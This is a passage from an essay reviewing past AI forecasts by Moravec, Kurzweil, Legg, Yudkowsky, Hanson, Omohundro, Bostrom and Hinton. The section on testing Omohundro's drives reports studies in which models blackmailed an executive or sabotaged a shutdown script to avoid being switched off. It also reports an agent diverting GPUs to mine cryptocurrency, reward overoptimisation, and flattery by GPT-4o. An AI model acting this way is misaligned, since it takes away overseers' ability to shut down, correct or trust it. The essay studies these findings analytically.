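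This was a good guess about how the computing needs of training and use would differ. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3. A machine running at Moravec's 100 trillion operations per second would take about a century to do that, but one a thousand times as fast would take about five weeks. In 2023 the essayist Gwern Branwen rated Moravec "pretty good" but thought he had played down training, overestimated progress in robotics and tended to give dates that were too early. The criticism about training fits Moravec's earlier texts better than his 1998 paper.

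Moravec underestimated what companies would pay. He thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to create one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. Companies now spend far more than that to train a single model, because they can copy it to any number of users. Moravec had discussed copying in the same paper, but did not apply it to the cost of a supercomputer.

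### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had built systems for recognising text and speech, made the trend his main argument. His "law of accelerating returns" held that the price and capacity of any information technology improve exponentially. He argued that when one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, the pressure to replace it produces another. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, traced the improvement in computing back to the 1890 US census and wrote that wars and depressions had not disturbed it.

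In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computation by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. The result, 20 million billion calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. He predicted that a computer costing a few thousand dollars would match it by 2019. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares the figure with an Apple desktop computer that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion operations per second, well over a thousand times too slow.

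Kurzweil also applied his law to the evolution of life and to technology in general. Armstrong and colleagues tested this by asking whether the law would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a worse Black Death might have set technology back by centuries, so they concluded the general law was almost certainly wrong. The version limited to computing did much better, because the trend had already continued through several changes of technology.

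In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil forecast that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He called the resulting transformation the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that he seems to agree elsewhere that the singularity would also need substantial progress in software.

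### Outside scores for Kurzweil

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* made enough dated predictions for people to test Kurzweil's record as a whole. Stuart Armstrong split its predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to assess them. Nine of the eighteen volunteers did so, each working through the list in a different random order. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019.

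| | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 172 | 105 |
| Assessors | 9 | 34 |
| Individual judgements | 531 | 3,078 |
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

The volunteers judged 42% of the 2009 predictions at least weakly true. Kurzweil had counted 147 predictions for that year and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He therefore rated 86% entirely or essentially correct.

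Part of the gap comes from how he interpreted his predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted phones in shirt pockets and music players pinned to blouses as examples. He also allowed himself a few years' delay, arguing that his predictions were for decades, not particular years. But the volunteers had also allowed two extra years, so lateness can't explain most of the difference.

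Kurzweil accused his critics of selection bias, because one had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. That complaint is fair for a short list but doesn't apply to the volunteers, who worked from all 172 statements. He has a better defence in how the predictions were counted. If one prediction fails and three others depend on it, an assessor who splits them up records four failures where Kurzweil might record one. Splitting could also help him. In one pair of statements, he predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys and that local roads would still be mostly conventional, and the second was easy to get right.

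*Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a separate group of volunteers found only 30% of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true, though their assessment was less rigorous because it was neither blinded nor randomised. Dan Luu got 7% for a different set, the predictions listed on Wikipedia. These percentages depend on which predictions are assessed and who judges them, as well as on the forecaster's accuracy. Armstrong and his co-authors considered 42% impressive for predictions made ten years ahead, many of them quite specific. They also thought Kurzweil's inflated self-assessment showed that he made poor use of feedback, and recommended paying more attention to his model than to his judgement.

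Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who called the 86% figure "stunning" without mentioning that Kurzweil had graded his own predictions. Diamandis was not a neutral source, because he and Kurzweil had founded Singularity University, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes as charging $15,000 for a nine-day course.

Volunteers marked 24% of the statements for 2019 as true or weakly true. The five they unanimously rejected all concerned virtual reality or artificial touch, including a prediction that phone calls would routinely carry high-resolution three-dimensional images. They gave the highest marks to predictions that there would still be a human underclass and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption.

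### Legg's distribution

In 2009 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published a probability distribution for the arrival of roughly human-level AI. The most likely year was about 2025 and the average was about 2028. AIgazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* describes a curve that stays low through the early 2010s, climbs steeply after 2020 and passes 50% by the late 2020s.

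The average is later than the peak because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. At the end of 2011, Legg left the forecast unchanged and described it as log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If the wait starts in 2009, Legg's average and peak imply about a 10% chance by 2021, 50% by 2027 and 90% by 2037.

In a 2011 interview he was less certain, giving human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The median hardly differs from that of his earlier forecast, but the later forecast would be less wrong if human-level AI took until the 2040s. Neither has failed so far, because even the narrower distribution puts more than half its probability after 2026.

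In his 2011 post, Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. Nobody had built such a system by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, when one network captioned images, held conversations and controlled a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

Gwern wrote in 2023 that everyone except Legg had been wrong about deep learning's prospects and timing. He counted himself and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky among those who got the timing wrong, and added that Legg had been wrong about other important things. In his account, Legg based his date half on projections of computing power like those of Moravec and Kurzweil, and half on enthusiasm for neuroscience discoveries of the mid-2000s that seemed to explain how the brain works. He wrote that DeepMind planned to wait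 for enough computing power and then assemble modules inspired by the brain, but that most of that neuroscience research had since been forgotten or abandoned, and language models owed little to biology.

That seems mostly right about the neuroscience, but "everyone except" is too strong about dates, since Moravec and Kurzweil had also pointed to the 2020s. Gwern also treated reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, as part of DeepMind's superseded plan. AI companies have since used it to train language models to reason, so that part of the plan looks better now than it did in 2023.

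### A right date and a right reason

Moravec and Kurzweil could both forecast roughly the right decade even if neither had estimated the brain's computing power correctly. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every *T* years, an error by a factor of *k* in the estimate for the brain moves the date by *T* × log₂ *k* years. Kurzweil's estimate was 200 times Moravec's, but with one doubling a year that difference moves the date by less than eight years.

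The reason behind a forecast has to be judged by what else it implied. Legg's reliance on neuroscience implied that successful systems would borrow heavily from the brain, and they mostly have not. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 computers would devote most of their calculations to neural networks and to genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating evolution. He saw early how important neural networks would become, but he expected engineers to wire them by a process resembling evolution, using designs taken from brain scans. Engineers instead trained them with gradient descent.

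Moravec's reasoning also led him to expect that robots would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals in the 2000s, before they could reason like people in the 2030s. AI can now prove theorems, but robots that do general housework are still not common. In the same 1991 essay, he explained why reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving, but he underestimated how long it would take to build machines that see and move well.

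Moravec wrote in the abstract of his 1998 paper that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get access to faster hardware, and this part of his argument has held up best. It doesn't depend on an exact estimate of the brain's computing power or on copying the brain's design. It also gives Legg's date some support even without the neuroscience, because Moravec had reached the 2020s from the price of computing alone.

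Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings, and most exchanges between teachers and students, would take place remotely. Both predictions were false in 2019 but came true for a time in 2020, because of the pandemic rather than for the reasons he had expected.

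## What early AI safety writers said about neural networks, 1996 to 2016

Eliezer Yudkowsky based his first published prediction of a date on the same kind of calculation as Moravec and Kurzweil. In 1996, as a teenager, he wrote the online essay *Staring into the Singularity*, and the blogger Papworth later quoted part of it. Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles every two years of work, and asked what would happen once computers did the work. The first doubling after machines match people takes two years. The faster machines take one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total is four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), after which speed becomes infinite.

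Yudkowsky predicted that computers would match the brain's raw processing power in 2021, which is close to Moravec's estimate. The four-year explosion is the weaker part of the argument, because it assumes that designing faster chips takes only thought. Engineers also have to build factories and test the chips, and neither speeds up just because the designers think faster.

### Target dates and forecasts

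Yudkowsky ended the passage by saying he would like to "do it sooner". *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) explained how. He proposed to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. He wanted it finished by 2010, or preferably 2005, though he wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date" and thought AI would arrive in about 2020 if progress continued at its current rate. He was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things molecule by molecule. He expected armies to use it in a war that might kill everyone, and he wanted a superhuman AI to exist first.

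He gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the midpoint, and added that recent news might have moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. The technology has not arrived, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. His date for AI was also too early, but by much less than Simon's or Minsky's.

In 2001 the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded the year before, expected its own AI to pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Ben Garfinkel cited Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast as a sign of overconfidence in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky has called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

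In the 1999 plan, Yudkowsky also denied that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He expected a mind to need an enormous amount of original design, more than any single project could pay for. He took as his model Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky's view was nearly the opposite of the scaling hypothesis, and it has held up badly, since language models come from a fairly simple training procedure with a great deal of text and hardware. He was more accurate about what AI would be used for. He thought source code was the natural domain of machine intelligence and expected the first profitable AI to be a programmer's assistant, beginning with an intelligent debugger.

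### Neural networks in 2008

In November 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a blog post about the supposed choice between logical AI and neural networks. He complained that enthusiasts had sold neural networks as a rebellion against logic when they were simply "a system with continuous parameters" adjusted to reduce error. He agreed that backpropagation worked well on many practical problems. He also wrote that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for thirty years, but that this alone proved nothing. He was harsher about symbolic AI, which he thought would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

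The post repeats the familiar story that Minsky and Papert's proof about exclusive-or killed neural network research for ten years. A commenter using the name Marvin Minsky replied that the author seemed not to have read Minsky and Papert's book. In the discussion, Yudkowsky wrote, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts."

In other posts he argued against the hope that a network would be intelligent because brains are networks. A network trained by backpropagation, he wrote, resembles biology "around as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim". He suggested that brains might have gained their abilities through long natural selection, and that being made of neurons might have nothing to do with it.

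Yudkowsky made a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a 2008 book chapter. He wrote that neural networks were opaque, because users could not tell how a network reached its decisions, and that this was hard to change. He was working towards "Friendly AI", an AI that would reliably act for people's good and keep that goal through every round of self-improvement. He feared that researchers would develop powerful, mature techniques that could produce an AI but not a friendly one.

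Gwern argued in 2023 that Yudkowsky's main objection to neural networks had always been their opacity. According to Gwern, Yudkowsky never denied that they could work and was wrong only about when, like almost everyone who looked at the unimpressive networks of 2008. Other readers replied that somebody who expected networks to succeed would not have written about voodoo dolls. One defender answered that Yudkowsky was mocking careless enthusiasts, and that the term "neural networks" in 2007 referred only vaguely to what later worked. The defender added that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about a promising but dangerous method. A critic replied that in that case Yudkowsky could have said nothing, or published an encrypted prediction to reveal later.

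The critics have the stronger case on method. The 1999 plan had already rejected simple principles plus hardware, and the 2008 posts give reasons to doubt the approach that have nothing to do with safety. In 2023 Yudkowsky told the interviewer Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had gone further than he had thought this kind of system would. Gwern's account of opacity also needs a qualification, because in the November post Yudkowsky called a neural network "more analyzable" than a logic program, on the grounds that more of its real work happens on a chip where one can look at it. But the warning in the chapter was specific and has held up. Researchers can now identify some of what happens inside a large network, but they can't fully explain how it reaches its answers.

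The November post also contained a prediction about safety research. Yudkowsky noted that it had taken seventeen years to get from the perceptron to backpropagation, an idea that looks obvious in retrospect, and concluded that it was foolish to put off work on Friendly AI because AI was thirty years away. Eighteen years later, AI has advanced much faster than the thirty-year estimate implied, and nobody has the theory of Friendly AI he wanted.

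### The debate with Hanson

Late in 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog they shared. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance and whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Their posts later became a book, which also includes a transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011.

Yudkowsky thought a "fast, local" jump in ability was likely. He defined fast as "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and expected the resulting system to be far more intelligent than anything else around. His main reason was the intelligence explosion that Good had described. He restated this in a 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

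The size of those returns determines whether the gains level off. If each improvement makes possible another *k* times as large, an initial gain of 1 grows to 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else, such as a shortage of hardware, stops it. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in the multiplication factor can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

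Hanson opened with a thought experiment about a company called UberTool, which plans to improve its own tools so quickly that it takes over much of the economy. He thought investors would be sceptical, because toolmakers depend on suppliers, customers and ideas from elsewhere. He expected AI to improve through many modest innovations that spread between firms.

He did not expect slow change, though. Earlier that year he had argued that the world economy once doubled every quarter of a million years, then about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. One more jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. Armstrong and colleagues doubted this pattern for the same reason they doubted Kurzweil's general law. If Europe had had little coal, for example, or the ancient Greeks had begun to industrialise, the earlier revolutions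 would have come at different times.

Hanson has been closer on speed so far. AI systems have improved over years, several companies have stayed within months of one another, and no project has taken over. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens after AI can do most of the work of improving AI, so it can't be judged yet. The growth Hanson predicted, with the economy doubling every month, hasn't begun either.

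Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson to being right about what an AI would need. Hanson praised Cyc, Lenat's long project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because he thought AI systems lacked knowledge more than clever architecture. He was right that they needed a vast amount of knowledge, but they got it by training on text. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that became the strongest Go player in the world within days without studying any human games, as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that success at one game was weak evidence of general ability. AlphaGo Zero did show how little hand-made knowledge a learning system might need, but it involved no self-improvement of the kind they had argued about.

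### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro focused more on what a capable AI would do than on how soon it would arrive. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) begins with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He wrote that without special precautions it would "resist being turned off" and would try to break into other machines to copy itself and gather resources regardless of anyone's safety.

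In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a robot built to win chess games would have reasons to stay on, acquire computing power and protect its goal. It can't win games if it is switched off, more computing power would help it find better moves, and it would play less chess if somebody gave it a different goal. None of this requires fear or ambition, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal that a system could pursue more successfully with more time and resources.

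Omohundro also thought such systems would make their preferences consistent. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap B for A, A for C and C for B, and end up where it started with less money. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that an agent can avoid such losses by acting as if it were maximising a single score, called expected utility.

The chess robot passage sounds unconditional apart from its reference to precautions. But Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his thesis is a conditional prediction. Armstrong and his co-authors split it into two claims. They thought it nearly certain that an AI *could* develop these drives, because each step would help it achieve the goal it already has. They argued that further assumptions are needed to conclude that AIs very probably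 *would* develop them.

- People don't behave like the chess robot. Many turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational. Anyone who thinks an AI could have any motivation that a human has must explain why AIs would be so different.
- An agent that is exploitable in theory may lose very little in practice. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but they rarely lose money in the same way again and again.
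- Turning oneself into a strict maximiser is risky. An agent that does not fully understand its own values could leave some out and lose them for good.
- Any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function, if the function is complicated enough. The prediction of dangerous behaviour works best if the AI's goals are simple.

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that Omohundro's argument was much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. They compared it to the supply and demand curves of economics, which are useful even though real people depart from them. Critics had often proposed easy ways to avoid the danger, and people who took it seriously had found a flaw each time. The co-authors treated this as modest evidence that the warning deserved attention.

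### Testing the drives in language models

Nobody could test any of this in 2008, but researchers can now put language models in situations where staying switched on would help them finish a task.

In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, had models manage email at a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Nobody had told the models to protect themselves. When the researchers removed both the threat and any conflict over the model's goal, the blackmail almost disappeared.

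Telling Claude Opus 4 not to endanger people or exploit personal information cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers had built the story so that the model had few harmless options.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. Partway through solving easy mathematics problems, a model received a warning that its computer would shut down when it asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

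Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When they stated plainly that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade's larger study that autumn still found that some models sometimes interfered despite an explicit instruction not to, at rates as high as 97% in some set-ups.

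An AI agent has also gathered resources, though outside a controlled experiment. At the end of 2025, a team connected with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent it was training had diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency without being asked.

These results fit Armstrong and colleagues' reading well. The behaviour occurs without anyone programming it, which is what Omohundro's critics had most reason to doubt. But a sentence in the prompt can sharply reduce or remove it, so it is not yet as persistent as the chess robot's. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation, that the model was trying to finish its task, is also compatible with Omohundro's argument, in which self-protection is only a means to an end.

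### What Bostrom said about routes and dates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these arguments to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He had started out making forecasts like Moravec's. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, first published in 1998, compared estimates of the brain's computing power with the growth in processor speeds, which by the latest figures at the time were doubling as often as every twelve months. It made the case for superhuman AI arriving within the first third of the twenty-first century, a period that has not yet ended.

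By 2014 Nick Bostrom was more cautious. In *Superintelligence* he discussed five routes to superintelligence: AI, emulating a scanned human brain, improving human intelligence biologically, linking brains to computers, and improving networks and organisations of people. He thought AI was the most likely to succeed first and expected learning to be central to its design, but he did not single out neural networks. He thought engineers might also borrow from the brain without fully understanding it, and he considered that route particularly unsafe.

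Bostrom was also reluctant to name a year. He reported surveys in which experts gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, assuming no serious disruption to science. He thought the experts had given too little probability to later dates. He was closer to Yudkowsky on the speed of the final step, and judged it unlikely that going from human-level AI to something far beyond it would take decades.

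In 2014, Bostrom wrote that Go programs were improving by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if this continued. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. This was about eight years sooner than the trend implied, because AlphaGo used a new method based on neural networks.

In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni criticized the surveys that Bostrom had relied on and polled leading AI researchers himself. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5% put superintelligence more than 25 years away or said it would never come. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date. They were right about the book, whose central claim was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be extremely dangerous whenever it arrived, so a survey about timing cannot refute it.

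### Amodei and the question-answering machine

In October 2013 Yudkowsky met three sceptical acquaintances to discuss the strategy of his institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They were Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded Anthropic. MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, also took part. The edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), records what several people who later became influential expected before deep learning transformed the field.

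Muehlhauser guessed that the quickest route to general AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Yudkowsky was not very worried about the machine learning of the time, as long as nobody used it to control a system's changes to itself. But he said he would be "much more worried" about the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon. In 2008 he had also used the example of a moon-sized computer, to say that symbolic AI would fail at any size, so by 2013 he evidently thought that computing power alone could make some learning methods dangerous.

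The group also discussed whether an AI could be built only to answer questions. Gwern wrote in 2023 that Amodei seemed to have thought neural networks would have no particular goals, or goals that people could easily align, and would be easy to confine to answering questions. By Gwern's account, Amodei also expected networks to look things up in databases and manipulate symbols transparently. Gwern thought this view looked worse in hindsight.

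This account partly substitutes Steinhardt's example for Amodei's own suggestion. Steinhardt was describing how Amodei's view differed from Yudkowsky's. He imagined a system that turned a question into logical form and consulted a large relational database, and said that Amodei thought such a system plausible. Amodei did not object, but he suggested something different himself, that a system might have "a very agent-like, goal-like process" inside it and still not conceive of itself as doing more than printing an answer on a screen. He also thought it would be dangerous for an AI to include people's reactions to its answers in its plans, and wondered whether designers could limit that feedback.

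The summary by MIRI (2014), which all the participants approved, is more reliable evidence than either retelling. According to the summary, Amodei and Steinhardt thought a question-answering system was "relatively plausible" and that examining its internal state "should not be too hard". Yudkowsky thought such a system would be really hard to build. In the conversation he said that a version without goals would take another fifty years beyond Friendly AI.

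OpenAI released ChatGPT, a machine that answered questions, in 2022, before anyone had built Friendly AI. So Yudkowsky was wrong about the order, at least for systems of that ability. Amodei and Steinhardt were too optimistic about seeing inside such a system. Companies soon gave these systems tools and trained them to carry out long tasks, because customers wanted the work done. Gwern is right that the idea of a safely confined network looks poor now, though one reason is that developers had little interest in confining it.

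### Understanding human values and acting on them

The same conversation contains some of the best evidence in a later dispute, which Matthew Barnett started with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). By then GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly, and some people had concluded that MIRI was wrong, because its writers had supposedly predicted that AI would not understand human values. Barnett opened with a note saying that this was not his argument. His claim was narrower and depends on separating three things.

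1. An AI may understand what people value, in the sense that it could predict their judgements.
2. People may have a working function that tells them how good or bad any outcome is. An AI's private understanding does not provide this, because the AI might lie or stay silent.
3. An AI may actually care about what people value and act on it.

Barnett argued that MIRI had treated providing the function as a hard and important problem, mainly because human values are complex. He thought GPT-4 came close to doing this because it would openly tell people which outcomes were good, about as reliably as an average person. He therefore thought MIRI's writers should admit that one part of the problem had turned out easier than they expected. He agreed that making an AI care about good outcomes was a separate matter.

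Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger answered that they had always expected a superintelligence to know what people wanted, and had thought the hard part would be making it care. They have good evidence for this. Bensinger published an essay in 2013 called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, and Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that an AI told to make people happy might understand that its programmers had meant something else and still do what its goal specified.

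In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people smile by making them happy, then covers the universe in smiley faces once it is powerful enough. Amodei and Steinhardt objected that an AI which could not tell happiness from a smiley face would be too dysfunctional to become that powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI "totally understood the difference" and that the programmers had misunderstood it by judging it on its past behaviour.

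The same pages also contain support for Barnett. Steinhardt suggested that an AI would have a concept of what people really want, among perhaps a thousand concepts it used to predict people, but that nothing would connect this concept to the AI's actions. Yudkowsky objected that an AI built to maximise paperclips would have no natural category for what people want, as opposed to what they can be persuaded to approve. In the approved summary he also said it would be "extremely hard" to write down a family of possible goals that included the right one, unless the family was broad enough to contain every computable goal.

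Yudkowsky made a similar point in his 2008 chapter, where he asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling faces would also accept a tiny drawing of a smiling face. In that case the network learns the wrong concept from its training examples, a problem that comes before any question of what the AI cares about.

In Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a wish-granting machine gets your mother out of a burning building by blowing up the building and throwing her clear. Barnett's supporters read this as a claim that human values are too complicated to specify. Yudkowsky has since added a note saying that people misrepresent the story when they cite it as a prediction that superintelligences would fail to understand values. He is right that the machine is not an AI and has no understanding, but the story does illustrate his argument that no short list of instructions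 will capture what a person wants, which is the part Barnett cares about.

These writers expected that people would find it very hard to obtain a usable description of human values before a superintelligence existed, and they gave this as one reason to expect disaster. They did not predict that the superintelligence would misunderstand people. Language models have made such a description much easier to obtain than the writers expected. How much easier is still disputed, because a description can work for ordinary cases and fail when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest, a problem that MIRI's writers called edge instantiation. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured a small version of this problem. They trained a language model to score highly with a network that imitated a "true" scorer. The true score rose at first, then fell as training continued, while the imitation's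 score kept rising.

Steinhardt made another prediction in 2013 that retellings of the quarrel usually leave out. Yudkowsky had asked who was working on how an AI could arrive at the right goals. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that was "still going to be true in 30 years". Steinhardt answered that as people wanted AI to pursue more complicated goals, they would look for ways to specify those goals without writing them by hand. He added that some researchers had already started, with programs that inferred a driver's goals from how they drove. His prediction has come true. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Amodei, trained programs on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, and companies later used the same approach to turn language models into assistants.

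But Yudkowsky had also warned that a category learned from human agreement would "include all the ways you fool humans". Models trained on approval do tend to flatter people, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users.

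## Deep learning's advocates and critics, 2012 to 2019

Papert complained in 1988 that connectionists had tested their networks only on toy problems. The ImageNet challenge of 2012 was a much harder test. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and their programs had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained, missed the right category 15.3% of the time. The next best entry, which relied on hand-designed features, missed it 26.2% of the time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a long-time critic of inflated claims about AI, wrote in 2021 that the result had "shocked everyone" and changed both machine learning and computer vision.

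The competition showed that backpropagation could train a network with 60 million weights on realistic photographs, and that the features it learned could beat the ones people had designed. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics cards] and bigger datasets to become available". Results did improve, and in 2015 the winning network had 152 layers and an error rate of 3.6%, though its designers had also needed a new way of connecting the layers.

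Nobody knew in 2012 whether the same approach would work for language or reasoning, or for tasks without a million labelled examples. Marcus made this point in *The New Yorker* that November, writing that Hinton had built a better ladder, but that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon.

### Hinton on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. He said people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was "just completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better", as quoted in Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). Hinton added that it might take ten years, and that there were already plenty of radiologists.

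He predicted how accurately networks would read scans. His advice about training also implied that hospitals would need few new radiologists. The two predictions have turned out very differently.

Networks did well on some narrow tasks within five years. In January 2020, Google researchers reported that their network had beaten all six radiologists in a test of finding breast cancer on mammograms. But good results in one hospital often did not carry over to another. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues tested networks that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. A network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, and because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than others, it could use the source of the X-ray as a clue instead of looking at the lungs.

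No system in 2021 read the full range of scans better than a radiologist, so Hinton's five-year forecast was wrong as a general claim. The ten-year version looks much more accurate. In September 2026 Alibaba published a general-purpose imaging model in *Science*, and one Chinese headline described it as the first to reach expert level.

The number of radiologists in US Medicare data rose about 17% between 2014 and 2023, according to the Neiman Health Policy Institute. In 2025 US hospitals offered about 1,200 radiology training places, a record. Hospitals also adopted AI. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 900 entries for radiology, though many of them sharpen images or take measurements and do not make diagnoses.

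Hinton has explained the error at least twice. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In a June 2026 interview, which Bolt quotes at length, he called the prediction "way early" and gave two reasons.

- Demand for scans is elastic. When AI makes a scan quicker and cheaper to interpret, hospitals do more scans. If AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and the number of scans doubles, hospitals need as many radiologists as before.
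- He had misunderstood the job. His model was a former student, a doctor with a physics PhD who did not much like people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. Most radiologists do more than that.

Both reasons concern jobs and are good explanations, but neither would have stopped hospitals from following his advice in 2016. Radiologists take years to train, so halting their training then would have left hospitals short of them now.

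### How people retell the radiology prediction

Most retellings of Hinton's prediction mention his five-year deadline but not his ten-year one. On 18 September 2026, one account on a Chinese news portal posted two articles about Alibaba's medical imaging model. 新浪网's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), whose headline begins "Hinton was wrong!", gives only the five-year deadline. 新浪网's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026), which was posted three hours later and came from the technology site 快科技, gives both. Ten days later, 快科技 reported Jensen Huang's version, which leaves out the ten years and adds that Hinton told medical schools to stop admitting students. The report, which 凤凰网 carried, did not correct him.

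Huang also said that AI now analyses medical images better than people do. So he accepts Hinton's forecast about accuracy, at least for 2026, while citing the forecast about jobs as proof of Hinton's poor judgement.

The evidence against Hinton changes in retelling too. Bolt writes that the number of radiologists is projected to grow by about 26% over the coming decades, which matches a Neiman projection for 2023 to 2055. Dans (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, reports that demand for radiologists has risen by 26% since the prediction, which turns a forecast for 2055 into a claim about the past decade.

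*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) discusses the remark alongside a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Hinton was talking about radiologists, who interpret scans, rather than technologists, who take them. Still, one would expect a shortage of technologists if cheaper interpretation had increased demand for scans.

### Marcus's ten limits

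In January 2018 Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which listed ten limits of the method. He gave no test for any of them, so the entries in the right-hand column of this table are judgements.

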